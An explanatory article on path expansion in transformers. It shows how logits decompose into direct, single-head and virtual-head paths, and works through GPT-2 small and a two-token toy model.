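# Path expansion: attributing a transformer's outputs to its weights and to combinations of components

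## The parts of a transformer that can be given credit

Path expansion rewrites a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, as a sum of routes from the input text to the output scores. Each route contributes a number, which is the product of weights (the values fixed by training) and a few quantities that the model computes for each input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks, use the expansion to trace a prediction back to the parts that produced it. This works because a transformer builds its output almost entirely by addition.

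### One prediction from start to finish

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 small, released by OpenAI in 2019, is far less capable than current models, but interpretability researchers still use it as their standard example. According to *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (Taylor, 2024), it has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, room for 1,024 tokens of text, and a vector of 768 numbers at each token position. It has 12 attention layers, each with 12 heads and followed by an MLP layer. Suppose the input is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the token to predict is "Mary".

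The model first looks up a vector for each input token in its embedding matrix. GPT-2 also adds a vector for the token's position. The result is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector to which every layer adds its output. Each token has its own stream, and the model makes its prediction from the last token's stream.

An attention head then computes three 64-number vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. To set how much position i takes from an earlier position j, it computes the dot product of the query at i and the key at j, and divides by the square root of 64. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern. The head averages the value vectors with these weights, and an output matrix converts the average into a 768-number vector, which the model adds to the stream at position i. Attention heads are the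 only part of a transformer that moves information between positions.

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the 768-number stream vector by a matrix to get 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, multiplies the result by a second matrix to get 768 numbers again, and adds those to the stream. Each of the 3,072 intermediate values is a neuron.

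Before a layer does any of this, it normalizes the vector it has read. Layer normalization subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Newer models such as Llama 2 skip the mean and divide by the root mean square, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain. The placement matters here more than the formula: modern models normalize the copy that a layer reads and leave the stream itself alone. (The division and the MLP's nonlinear function are still what make the expansion approximate in full models, a problem for a later section.)

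The model applies one more normalization after the last layer. Then the unembedding matrix converts the final vector at the last position into 50,257 logits, one for each candidate next token. A logit is a candidate's score before a final softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

### Every component adds to the same vector

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and at any depth it is simply the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Write x_0 for the embedding at the last position and W_U for the unembedding matrix. Multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and then adding, so, leaving aside the final normalization,

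logits = W_U x_0 + (W_U × output of each head, summed) + (W_U × output of each MLP layer, summed)

Every term on the right is a list of 50,257 numbers. The entries for "Mary" add up exactly to the logit for "Mary".

The separate term for each head needs an argument, because the usual description of attention has no such terms. In the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, a layer stacks the results of its heads into one long vector and multiplies that by a single output matrix. In GPT-2 small the stacked vector has 12 × 64 = 768 entries and the matrix is 768 × 768. Now cut the matrix into twelve blocks of 64 columns. Each block only ever meets the 64 entries that came from one head, and so

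W_O [r_1; r_2; … ; r_12] = W_O^1 r_1 + W_O^2 r_2 + … + W_O^12 r_12

where r_h is the averaged value vector of head h and W_O^h is its block. This is an identity, with no approximation in it. Programmers prefer the stacked form because one large multiplication runs faster than twelve small ones. For assigning credit the split form is better, since it shows twelve heads working in parallel, each with its own output.

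A component is an attention head, an MLP layer or the embedding, each treated as one unit that writes to the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 MLP layers and one embedding, or 157 components in total.

### The weight matrices and their products

Vectors here are columns, so the rightmost matrix in a product acts first. Ferrando and colleagues use rows, which reverses the order of every product. We omit the head superscript when discussing only one head.

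| Matrix | Shape | In GPT-2 small | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_E | d_model × n_vocab | 768 × 50,257 | embeds a token |
| W_U | n_vocab × d_model | 50,257 × 768 | turns the final stream vector into logits |
| W_Q, W_K, W_V | d_head × d_model | 64 × 768 | make a head's queries, keys and values |
| W_O | d_model × d_head | 768 × 64 | writes a head's result to the stream |
| W_OV = W_O W_V | d_model × d_model | 768 × 768, rank at most 64 | maps what a head reads to what it writes |
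| W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K | d_model × d_model | 768 × 768, rank at most 64 | scores pairs of positions for attention |
| W_in | d_mlp × d_model | 3,072 × 768 | feeds the stream into an MLP layer |
| W_out | d_model × d_mlp | 768 × 3,072 | writes the neurons back to the stream |

With the two products, a head takes two lines. Let x_i be the (normalized) stream vector at position i, and A_ij the weight that position i gives to position j:

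score of j for i = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / √d_head

output at i = sum over j of A_ij W_OV x_j

W_QK determines where the head attends, and W_OV determines what it writes once it attends there. The four smaller matrices appear only inside these products, and we work with the products because the smaller matrices can change without affecting what the head does. For example, if we replace W_V by M W_V and W_O by W_O M⁻¹, where M is any invertible 64 × 64 matrix, every entry of both matrices may change, but W_OV stays the same and so does the head's behavior.

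The products are low-rank because everything a head moves has to pass through 64 numbers. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its output can take, and a product's rank can't exceed the smallest dimension of any of its factors. W_OV therefore ignores at least 704 of the 768 directions in the stream. It has 589,824 entries, but its two factors hold only 98,304 numbers in total. W_U W_OV W_E, which extends W_OV to the whole vocabulary at both ends, has about 2.5 billion entries but still a rank of at most 64, so Elhage and colleagues advise keeping such matrices in factored form.

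The same kind of multiplication connects components in different layers. If one MLP layer writes with W_out and a later one reads with W_in, the later W_in times the earlier W_out is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix. Each entry measures how strongly one early neuron pushes one late neuron through the stream, before normalization rescales it. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. The model doesn't store them, but its weights determine them for every pair of layers, however far apart, because the layers in between only add to the stream. Some of what those layers add may cancel an earlier output, and the same researchers saw hints of heads and neurons that write the negative of what they read. Such a cancellation counts as a further contribution with the opposite sign and doesn't change the virtual weight. When one head feeds the values of another, the product is the later W_V times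 the earlier W_O, which is only 64 × 64.

Several large models of 2026 have changed the plain sum that all this relies on. *Attention Residuals* (2026), a technical report by the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, argues that the stream grows with depth, which makes each layer's contribution relatively small. It instead makes the input to each layer a weighted average of the earlier outputs, with weights that depend on the input. Kimi used this design in its 2.8-trillion-parameter K3 model, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a version that groups layers into blocks of eight. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) widens the stream into several parallel streams and mixes them between layers, with coefficients that partly depend on the input.

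Credit can still be assigned in these designs, but the bookkeeping is more complicated. If we hold the mixing coefficients at the values they took on a given input, the link between an earlier layer and a later one is the ordinary virtual weight times a single number. In a standard transformer, that number is always 1. In the Kimi design, it is the averaging weight. In DeepSeek's, it is a product of the mixing matrices along the way, which also reduces to one number. Because of this extra factor, the strength of a connection in the Kimi and DeepSeek designs can no longer be read from the weights alone.

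### Component, path or parameter

Credit for the token "Mary" can go to units of very different kinds, and each answers its own question.

Crediting components means measuring how much each head, MLP layer or embedding added to the logit. The terms of the sum above give these amounts, and researchers call this method direct logit attribution. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) applies it to the task of the Mary and John sentence, for which Wang and colleagues had identified a circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 small. The circuit includes "name mover" heads, which copy "Mary" to the output, and "S-inhibition" heads, which suppress "John". Direct logit attribution gives more credit to the name movers because they write the answer. It gives little credit to a head that works mostly by influencing other heads, even if the output depends heavily on that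 head.

A path is one route from an input token to a logit through a chosen sequence of components, skipping the rest. Crediting paths splits a component's contribution according to what fed it. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) does something similar on the same circuit. Starting from a given head, it ranks the earlier heads by the credit they receive through one chosen input of that head. The paper also warns that a component can contribute a great deal and still be causally unnecessary. A component's contribution is what it added in the computation that took place, which can differ from its causal effect, meaning what changes when someone alters it. For example, the circuit includes backup heads that take over when the name movers fail, so removing a name mover may change the logit by less than the name mover had added to it.

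Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and crediting them means identifying which ones were responsible for an output. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) attempts to attribute outputs to weights as well as to internal representations. Each weight can belong to many paths and each path can use many weights, so crediting parameters is not a finer-grained version of crediting paths. For example, a head's W_OV is part of every path through that head, and a path through three heads multiplies three such matrices together. There can also be far more paths than parameters. GPT-2 small has 157 components and about 124 million parameters. At each of its 12 attention layers, a path can enter one of 12 heads or skip the layer, which gives 13^12 possible paths, or about 23 trillion, without counting the MLP layers.

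### Where the idea comes from

The picture of a network as a collection of paths is older than its use on transformers. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied image-recognition networks in which each block adds its output to its input. For an input y_0 and two blocks f_1 and f_2, the output is

y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0))

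Data can enter or skip each block, which gives 2^n paths through n blocks, and deleting one block removes half of them. Veit and colleagues deleted blocks from a trained network that had 54. Deleting any single block made no noticeable difference, except for the few that shrink the image, whereas deleting any layer of a conventional network reduced its accuracy to chance. With ten blocks deleted, about one path in a thousand remained, but the error rate was still only around 0.2. However, these paths are routes through the network and have no values of their own. The blocks are nonlinear, so f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0)) does not split into a part due to y_0 and a part due to f_1(y_0).

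Attention does split into separate terms once its pattern is given. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) proves that the output of a network made only of attention layers is a sum over paths, plus a constant. Each path's term has the form P X W, where X holds the input vectors, P is the input-dependent product of the attention patterns along the path, and W is the fixed product of the path's weight matrices. A skipped layer counts as an extra "head" whose attention pattern and weight matrix are both the identity.

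"Attention is not all you need" uses the path decomposition to prove that, without skip connections and MLP layers, the vectors at all positions become identical extremely fast as layers are added. The paper also tests paths of different lengths in isolation, in three small models trained to memorize label sequences, sort letters and find convex hulls. Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8 on memorization, 0.6 on sorting and 0.65 on convex hulls, while long paths did little better than guessing. These results suggest that short paths matter more than long ones in models with six layers and two or three heads per layer, but they are thin evidence about large language models. A path that is useless alone may also still matter as a correction to the others.

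Later in 2021, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic called the decomposition path expansion and used it to work out from the weights what small attention-only models had learned. They wrote that their mathematical observations were mostly not new, and credited Dong and colleagues with "deriving the same structure". They saw their contribution as using this way of thinking to reverse-engineer models.

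## Expanding a one-layer model into paths

The simplest transformer has no layers. It embeds the current token and immediately unembeds it, so its logits are W_U W_E t, where t is the token as a one-hot vector (a column with a 1 in the token's row and 0 everywhere else). Because this model can't use earlier tokens, it can at best learn bigram statistics, meaning which tokens tend to follow which. Elhage and colleagues point out that the ideal W_U W_E approximates the log-probability of each next token given the current one.

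The same product appears in every larger transformer as the direct path, which runs from embedding to output without passing through any layer. There it mostly supplies bigram statistics that the other paths leave out, such as how often "Obama" follows "Barack". Transformers also learn bigrams early in training. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) derives output weights that, at this stage, score tokens by how often they follow the input token. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes two-layer attention-only models that behave first like a zero-layer model and then like a one-layer model before developing further.

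### From a product of layers to a sum of paths

Now add one attention layer, still without MLPs. Place the one-hot vectors of the whole prompt side by side, so that t becomes a matrix with one column per position. The model computes three things in turn:

X_0 = W_E t

X_1 = X_0 + sum over heads h of W_OV^h X_0 (A^h)ᵀ

logits = W_U X_1

The second line is the formula for a head's output, written for all positions at once. Substituting each line into the next gives

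logits = W_U W_E t + sum over h of W_U W_OV^h W_E t (A^h)ᵀ

The attention pattern multiplies from the right and mixes positions, while the weight matrices multiply from the left and change the vector at each position, so the order of the two operations doesn't matter. The tensor product A ⊗ W denotes both operations together, applying W to the vector at every position and mixing the positions according to A. When two such operations follow one another, their parts multiply separately, so (A ⊗ W)(B ⊗ V) = AB ⊗ WV.

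Embedding and unembedding move nothing between positions, so their position part is the identity matrix, Id. The whole model T is then a product with one factor per layer:

T = (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + sum over h of A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) · (Id ⊗ W_E)

Multiplying out the brackets, exactly as one would turn u(1 + a + b)e into ue + uae + ube, gives

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + sum over h of A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)

The path expansion of a one-layer model rewrites a product with one factor per layer as a sum with one term per path through the model. With 12 heads, the sum has 13 terms, one for the direct path and one for each head.

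Each head's term covers many individual paths, one for every pair of positions and every pair of tokens. Written as an array, a tensor product contains every entry of one matrix times every entry of the other, as Taylor explains. The path from token s at position j, through one head, to the logit of token c at position i therefore has the value

path value = A_ij × (entry of W_U W_OV W_E in row c, column s)

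The derivation leaves out biases, normalization and position. Biases are easy to handle, because an extra dimension that always equals one can reproduce them. The normalization before the first attention layer acts on each embedding separately, so we can apply it to W_E once. The final normalization is harder, and a later section covers it. Elhage and colleagues trained models that add position vectors only when computing queries and keys, so position affects A but is never added to the stream. In a model like GPT-2, which adds position vectors to the stream, each term splits further into a part due to tokens and a part due to positions. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) writes out this split for a model with one layer and one head.

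### A model with two tokens

To illustrate the formula, we use a model small enough to work by hand, which we will extend in later sections. Its vocabulary is A and B, its residual stream has two dimensions, and its one attention head has dimension 1. W_E and W_U are both the 2 × 2 identity, so A enters the stream as (1, 0), B enters as (0, 1), and the two numbers in the final stream vector are the logits of A and B. The head's value matrix W_V is [1 0], and its output matrix W_O is the column (0.5, 2). The prompt is "A B", and the last position attends 0.8 to A and 0.2 to B, weights we take as given for now.

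The direct path starts from the last token, B. Since W_U W_E is the identity, the path adds 0 to the logit of A and 1 to the logit of B.

In the head, W_V maps A to 1 and B to 0. Their weighted average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, which W_O maps to (0.4, 1.6). Adding the direct path's output gives the model's logits, (0.4, 2.6).

| Path | Adds to logit of A | Adds to logit of B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, from B | 0 | 1 |
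| Through the head, from A | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Through the head, from B | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.4 | 2.6 |

The final softmax gives B a probability of about 90%, compared with 73% from the direct path alone. These probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits. The head contributes 1.2 of the full 2.2 gap, which is less than it adds to B's logit because it also raises A's logit a little.

The entry 1.6 is a product of four weights and one attention weight. In the order in which the signal meets them, they are

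1.6 = 1 (W_E, from A to stream dimension 1) × 1 (W_V, from dimension 1 to the head) × 0.8 (attention to A) × 2 (W_O, from the head to dimension 2) × 1 (W_U, from dimension 2 to B)

Every other chain of weights from A through the head to B contains a zero. In a larger model, a path value is a sum of many such products, one for each combination of the stream dimension the head reads, the internal dimension it uses, and the stream dimension it writes. With the dimensions of GPT-2 small, a single path value is the sum of 768 × 64 × 768, or about 38 million, products. Multiplying the matrices together computes this sum, but there is no unique way to divide the 1.6 among the five factors.

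### Freezing the attention pattern

The attention pattern A depends on the tokens, so the expansion is linear in them only when A is held fixed. For a head in the first layer, A is the softmax of tᵀ W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E t / √d_head, with future positions masked out. Changing the prompt therefore changes both what the head reads and how much weight it gives each position.

Elhage and colleagues deal with this by imagining two runs of the model on the same prompt. In the first, they record every attention pattern. In the second, they freeze the patterns, holding them at the recorded values regardless of the tokens. The softmax inside the head was the only nonlinear step before the logits, so with the patterns fixed, the logits are a linear function of the tokens. Each token then contributes separately, and the contributions add up to the actual logits. Without freezing, the statement "token A contributed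 1.6 to the logit of token B" would have no definite meaning.

Later papers still use this method. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing: Revealing Computational Graphs in Language Models* calls it "a standard approach" and also freezes the normalization. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) uses path expansion to list the connections in a small trained model. It keeps the same separation by treating the computation of queries, the computation of keys and the weighted sum as three separate nodes.

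A frozen model is exact only for the prompt its attention patterns came from. If the two-token model's prompt is reversed to "B A", the direct path gives (1, 0). The frozen head still puts 0.8 of its attention on the first position, where B contributes nothing, and 0.2 on A, so it adds (0.1, 0.4). The total is (1.1, 0.4), and the frozen model predicts A. But if the real head follows the token A wherever it appears and again gives it 0.8, the head adds (0.4, 1.6). The total is then (1.4, 1.6), and the real model predicts B. Frozen path values break down an output the model actually produced, and they can't be relied on to predict its output for a different prompt.

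### Reading the weights as skip-trigrams

Each head has two tables, both with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. In the OV table, W_U W_OV W_E, the column for a source token lists what the head adds to each logit at a position that attends fully to that token. In the QK table, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, the source token's column lists the attention score that the token receives from each possible current token, called the destination.

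A source token's column in the QK table gives its attention score from each destination token, and its column in the OV table gives its effect on each possible next token's logit. Combining the source with a high-scoring destination and a next token whose logit rises the most gives a skip-trigram, a pattern of the form [source] … [destination] [out]. For example, "keep … in mind" has "keep" as its source, "in" as its destination and "mind" as its output. In the two-token model, A's OV column is (0.5, 2), so the strongest skip-trigram is "A … B B". We haven't specified that model's QK table, but the attention split of 0.8 to 0.2 means that A's score must exceed B's by ln 4, or about 1.39, when B is the destination.

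In 2021 Elhage and colleagues examined these tables for one-layer models they had trained, typically with 12 heads of 64 dimensions each. A 12-head model has 24 tables, each with about 2.5 billion entries, so they searched for the largest entries. They found that most heads use much of their capacity for copying. The OV table raises the logit of whatever token the head attends to, and the QK table restricts attention to tokens that could plausibly come next.

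Some of the copying depends on how the tokenizer splits words. Tokenizers usually merge a word with the space before it, so " Ralph" is one token, but at the start of a paragraph, where there is no space, the name becomes "R" followed by "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". Other large entries reflect facts rather than copying. For example, if "Israel" appears earlier in the text, a "K" raises the logit of "nes", as in "Knesset", Israel's legislature.

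A few heads attended mainly by relative position, for instance to the current or previous token. Labels like "previous-token head" seldom describe everything a head does. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) examines a newer model in which one head with previous-token behavior puts only about 60% of its attention on the previous token.

Later work found skip-trigrams in other models, and evidence of them in how well models predict text. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) studied a single-layer model that also had an MLP simple enough to analyze from its weights. Among one head's skip-trigrams ending in a quotation mark, 99 of the top 100 weights involved a verb of speech, such as "say" or "whisper", followed by a comma or a colon. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) compared one-layer attention-only models trained on unique text with models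 whose training data included 10% repeated text. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the model trained with repeats was worse at predicting names that had already appeared, for which a one-layer model needs a copying skip-trigram.

The OV table is useful in deeper models too, with some adjustment. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined a head in the eleventh layer of GPT-2 small and replaced each plain embedding with the output of the first MLP layer for that token. The diagonal entries were consistently among the most negative in their columns, so the head lowers the logit of the token it attends to. In real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten whose logits it lowered the most in 78% of cases. This is good evidence that reading the weights can predict behavior, though it comes from one unusually consistent head.

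### Testing a head for copying

An OV table with 2.5 billion entries is too large to read, so Elhage and colleagues looked for a single number that would show whether a head copies, and they used eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix M is a vector v that M only rescales, so that Mv = λv. The number λ is its eigenvalue. For an OV table, v is a weighted group of tokens, such as plural nouns or different spellings of one word. If λ is positive, attending to the group raises the logits of the same group. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones, so a head whose eigenvalues are nearly all positive stands out.

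The usual score is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values. It is 1 when all the eigenvalues are positive and near 0 for a random matrix. It takes little computation because the products MN and NM share their nonzero eigenvalues, so we can replace the full OV table with W_V W_E W_U W_O, which is only 64 × 64. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying, which agreed with what the researchers saw when they inspected the tables. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) also found that the score correlates well with a measure of copying based on heads' activity in small attention-only models.

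The two-token model shows how the test can mislead. Its head has the OV table

| | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | 0.5 | 0 |
| Logit of B | 2 | 0 |

The eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0, so the score is 1, the maximum. Yet when the head attends to A, it raises B four times as much as A. The eigenvector for 0.5 is (1, 4), a mixture of one part A and four parts B that no real token matches. The head reproduces this mixture at half strength, but its output depends only on the A part.

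A table can even have only positive eigenvalues while some token lowers its own logit. Suppose attending to A adds (4, −2) to the logits of A and B, and attending to B adds (3, −1). The eigenvalues are 2 and 1, but B lowers its own logit by 1. This can happen because eigenvectors need not be at right angles to each other. Elhage and colleagues knew of such cases and treated positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying "on average", not as proof.

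Other tests look at tokens one at a time. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) uses a variant of a copy score from earlier work. The variant passes the stream vector after the first MLP layer through a head's OV matrix and counts how often a chosen token is among the five highest logits. If we kept only the highest logit, the head of the two-token model would correctly fail this test. *ReDeEP* (2024), on hallucinations in models that retrieve documents, uses the trace of the OV table (the sum of its diagonal) on the grounds that eigenvalues take too much computation. The trace equals the sum of the eigenvalues, so one large positive eigenvalue can outweigh many small negative ones. The 64 × 64 shortcut also removes most of the computation that using the trace is meant to avoid.

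Part of the difficulty is that copying has no sharp definition. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues saw heads that carry over the gender, number or tense of nearby words without repeating any particular word.

### Errors that one head cannot avoid

A skip-trigram involves three tokens, but no part of a head handles all three together. The attention score depends on the source and the destination, and the OV entry depends on the source and the output. If f(a, b, c) is the head's effect for source a, destination b and output c, it has roughly the form

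f(a, b, c) = f_1(a, b) × f_2(a, c)

Suppose a head raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its OV column for "keep" must then have high entries for both "mind" and "bay", say 3 each. If "in" attends to "keep" with weight 0.5, the head adds 1.5 to both "mind" and "bay". If "at" attends to "keep" with weight 0.4, the head adds 1.2 to both. The destination token can only scale the whole column, so the head also raises "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

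Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in trained models. They called the errors bugs but thought the trade-off was probably worthwhile for the model overall, and they did not settle how much the bugs hurt its predictions. The direct path can partly correct them by making "bay" less likely after "in", but it does so in every text, whether or not "keep" appeared earlier.

Theoretical work supports the same limit. In *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025) proved that one layer of attention without the softmax can exactly represent any sum of pairwise effects if the embedding has as many dimensions as there are distinct tokens. In their formula, each earlier token alone determines the content of its influence, and the current token affects only how strong that influence is. They proposed a different kind of attention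 to capture interactions among three or more tokens.

A second ordinary head would also solve the problem. One head could attend from "in" to "keep" and write "mind", while the other attends from "at" to "keep" and writes "bay". This division stops working neatly when there are more conflicting patterns than heads. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* describes small one-layer models trained in that situation, where each skip-trigram was spread over at least two heads. Looking at one of those heads alone would give a false picture of its function. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* later reported that the heads in a simpler two-head model together implemented a conditional rule that depended on the source token. Both results come from toy models, and Anthropic presented its own as preliminary.

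### Competition for attention

Skip-trigrams also leave something out. Attention weights sum to one, so a token that draws attention takes it away from the others.

We can add a third token, C, to the two-token model, with the head writing nothing from C. The softmax exponentiates the scores before normalizing them, and from B the exponentiated scores of A and B are in the ratio 4 to 1. If C is at the front of the prompt and its exponentiated score is 15 on the same scale, A's attention weight falls from 4/5 to 4/20, and its contribution to the logit of B falls from 1.6 to 0.4. C therefore removes most of the effect of "A … B B" without changing any of the table entries for A and B.

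With two heads, such switches can do things that no sum of skip-trigrams can. Suppose a prompt starts with P or R, continues with X or Y, and always ends in Q. The correct next token is T after P X and R Y, and F after P Y and R X. Let u be the amount the first token adds to T's lead over F, including any constant due to Q, and let v be the amount the second token adds. For a sum of skip-trigrams to be right every time, u(P) + v(X) and u(R) + v(Y) must both be positive, while u(P) + v(Y) and u(R) + v(X) must both be negative. This is impossible because the first two sums have the same total as the last two.

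Two attention heads can do this. If R is present, the first head attends almost entirely to R and writes nothing from it. Otherwise, it attends to the second token and raises T for X and F for Y. The second head works the same way with P in place of R, but it raises F for X and T for Y.

Elhage and colleagues introduced one-layer models as an ensemble of a bigram model and several skip-trigram models. That description is too narrow as an account of what such models can compute, because the attention pattern depends on every available source token, as a footnote in their paper acknowledges. Chris Olah, who worked on the paper, later described this dependence as competition between skip-trigrams, and compared it to proteins, where one that binds more strongly can block another. It doesn't affect path values for a given prompt, since they use the attention weights that actually occurred, but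 it is a problem for anyone who hopes to read a model's behavior from the tables without running it.

### In what sense such a model is understood

Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of a one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression, or a large database that one knows how to query. They fully understood the algorithm, but the model contains too much for anyone to hold in their head.

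For a single prompt, this seems right, because every logit is a sum of known terms, each with a source token, a head and an attention weight. General claims about the model are harder to make. A small entry in one head's table doesn't show that the model doesn't use a pattern, because another head may handle it. QK scores are comparable only among source tokens for the same destination, so searching the whole table for the largest scores can mislead. Source tokens also compete for attention, so an entry's effect depends on which other tokens tend to appear in the same text.

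*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* uses the expansion of one-layer, one-head models into a QK circuit, an OV circuit and a direct path as the starting point for mathematical proofs of how well those models perform. Such proofs reflect a stronger kind of understanding than being able to look up entries, but so far they cover very small models.

A one-layer model is also limited in what it can do. It can repeat an earlier token where its fixed tables make that token plausible, but it can't look up what followed the current token the last time it appeared. In *Attention with Markov*, Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on sequences in which each token depends only on the one before. Models with two or more layers consistently developed an induction head, a mechanism that estimates from the prompt which token follows which, but single-layer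 models could not form one.

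## Paths that pass through several heads

In a one-layer model, every head reads only the embeddings. Heads in a second attention layer also read the first layer's output, so they move some information that a first-layer head has already moved. The path expansion has a separate term for each of these two-head paths.

### Expanding two attention layers

The model is still a product with one factor per layer, so a second layer adds one more bracket. Let h1 run over the heads of the first layer and h2 over those of the second:

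T = (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + sum over h2 of A^{h2} ⊗ W_OV^{h2}) · (Id + sum over h1 of A^{h1} ⊗ W_OV^{h1}) · (Id ⊗ W_E)

Multiplying out the brackets gives

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E

+ sum over all heads h of A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)

+ sum over all pairs h1, h2 of A^{h2}A^{h1} ⊗ (W_U W_OV^{h2} W_OV^{h1} W_E)

With 12 heads in each layer, there is 1 direct path, 24 single-head terms and 144 two-head terms, or 169 in total. The direct path and the single-head terms have the same form as in the one-layer model. The single-head term for a second-layer head covers only what that head reads directly from the embeddings.

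The two-head terms are new. To see where they come from, follow one pair of heads. The first-layer head writes, at some position k, the sum over j of A^{h1}_kj W_OV^{h1} x_j, where x_j is the embedding at position j. The second-layer head, working at position i, takes a share A^{h2}_ik of whatever it finds at k and applies its own matrix W_OV^{h2}. Summing over every middle position k, the pair adds

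sum over j of (sum over k of A^{h2}_ik A^{h1}_kj) W_OV^{h2} W_OV^{h1} x_j

The inner sum is the entry in row i and column j of the matrix product A^{h2}A^{h1}. So the whole expression has the form of an ordinary head's output, with A^{h2}A^{h1} as its attention pattern and W_OV^{h2}W_OV^{h1} as its OV matrix. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. The name fits because the combined pattern is a proper attention pattern. Each of its rows is a weighted average of rows that sum to one, so it also sums to one. In a model the size of GPT-2 small, the combined OV matrix again has rank at most 64. In deeper models, three or more heads can combine in the same way.

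This kind of connection, where an earlier head feeds a later head's values, is called V-composition. An earlier head can also feed a later head's queries or keys, but that changes where the later head attends, and the expansion above treats attention patterns as fixed.

### A second layer for the two-token model

We add a second layer to the two-token model, with one head, again of dimension 1. The new head's value matrix W_V is [0 1] and its output matrix W_O is the column (1, 0), so it reads B's dimension of the stream and writes to A's. From the last position, it attends to each of the two positions with weight 0.5. Head 1 keeps the same weights and attention. We also need head 1's output at the first position, where it can attend only to A.

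After the first layer, the stream at the first position is (1, 0) + (0.5, 2) = (1.5, 2). At the last position it is (0.4, 2.6), as before. Head 2 reads the second number in each, 2 and 2.6, averages them to 2.3, and writes (2.3, 0). The logits are therefore (2.7, 2.6). The one-layer model predicted B by a margin of 2.2, and the two-layer model predicts A by 0.1.

The expansion splits these logits as follows.

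| Path | Adds to logit of A | Adds to logit of B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, from B | 0 | 1 |
| Through head 1, from A | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Through head 2, from B | 0.5 | 0 |
| Through both heads, from A | 1.8 | 0 |
| Total | 2.7 | 2.6 |

The fourth row is the virtual head. Half of head 2's attention goes to the first position, where head 1 read only A. The other half goes to the last position, where head 1 read 0.8 of A and 0.2 of B. The combined attention to A is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, which leaves 0.1 for B. The combined OV matrix, written row by row, is

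[0 1; 0 0] × [0.5 0; 2 0] = [2 0; 0 0]

Attending fully to A would thus add 2 to A's logit, so an attention weight of 0.9 adds 1.8. The virtual head copies A, although neither head does so alone. When head 1 attends to A, it mostly raises B's logit, and head 2 doesn't respond to A's embedding.

We can split the 1.8 further by the position where the signal passes from one head to the next. The first position contributes 1.0 (0.5 × 1 × 2) and the last contributes 0.8 (0.5 × 0.8 × 2).

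### Where two steps of attention can lead

Chaining two simple attention patterns can give a more useful one. Elhage and colleagues suggest that if one head attends to the subject of a clause and another to the previous clause, the pair could attend to the subject of the previous clause. They also often saw heads that attend to the previous token, but none that attend two tokens back. They suggest that virtual heads might already supply the useful information from two tokens back.

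However, a virtual head is less precise than the heads it combines, because errors in each attention pattern carry over into the product. The online reference *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* describes a typical previous-token head as putting, say, 0.8 of its attention on the previous token and 0.2 on the current one. A virtual head made of two such heads puts 0.64 on the token two back, 0.32 on the previous token and 0.04 on the current one.

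A virtual head cannot step back to a token and then forward to the next one, because each position in these models attends only to itself and earlier positions. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again. To repeat "Potter", the model has to read from the position just after the first "Harry", but a virtual head that steps back to the first "Harry" can carry information only from that token and those before it. Correspondingly, the product A^{h2}_ik A^{h1}_kj is zero whenever j comes after k. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) makes this point about virtual heads and uses it to motivate a modified attention layer that could do such lookups alone. Ordinary transformers do these lookups by having one head change where another attends.

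### What direct logit attribution hides

In the two-token model, direct logit attribution credits head 2 with 2.3 for A. Only 0.5 of this comes from head 2 alone. The other 1.8 comes through head 1, whose own credit for A is just 0.4.

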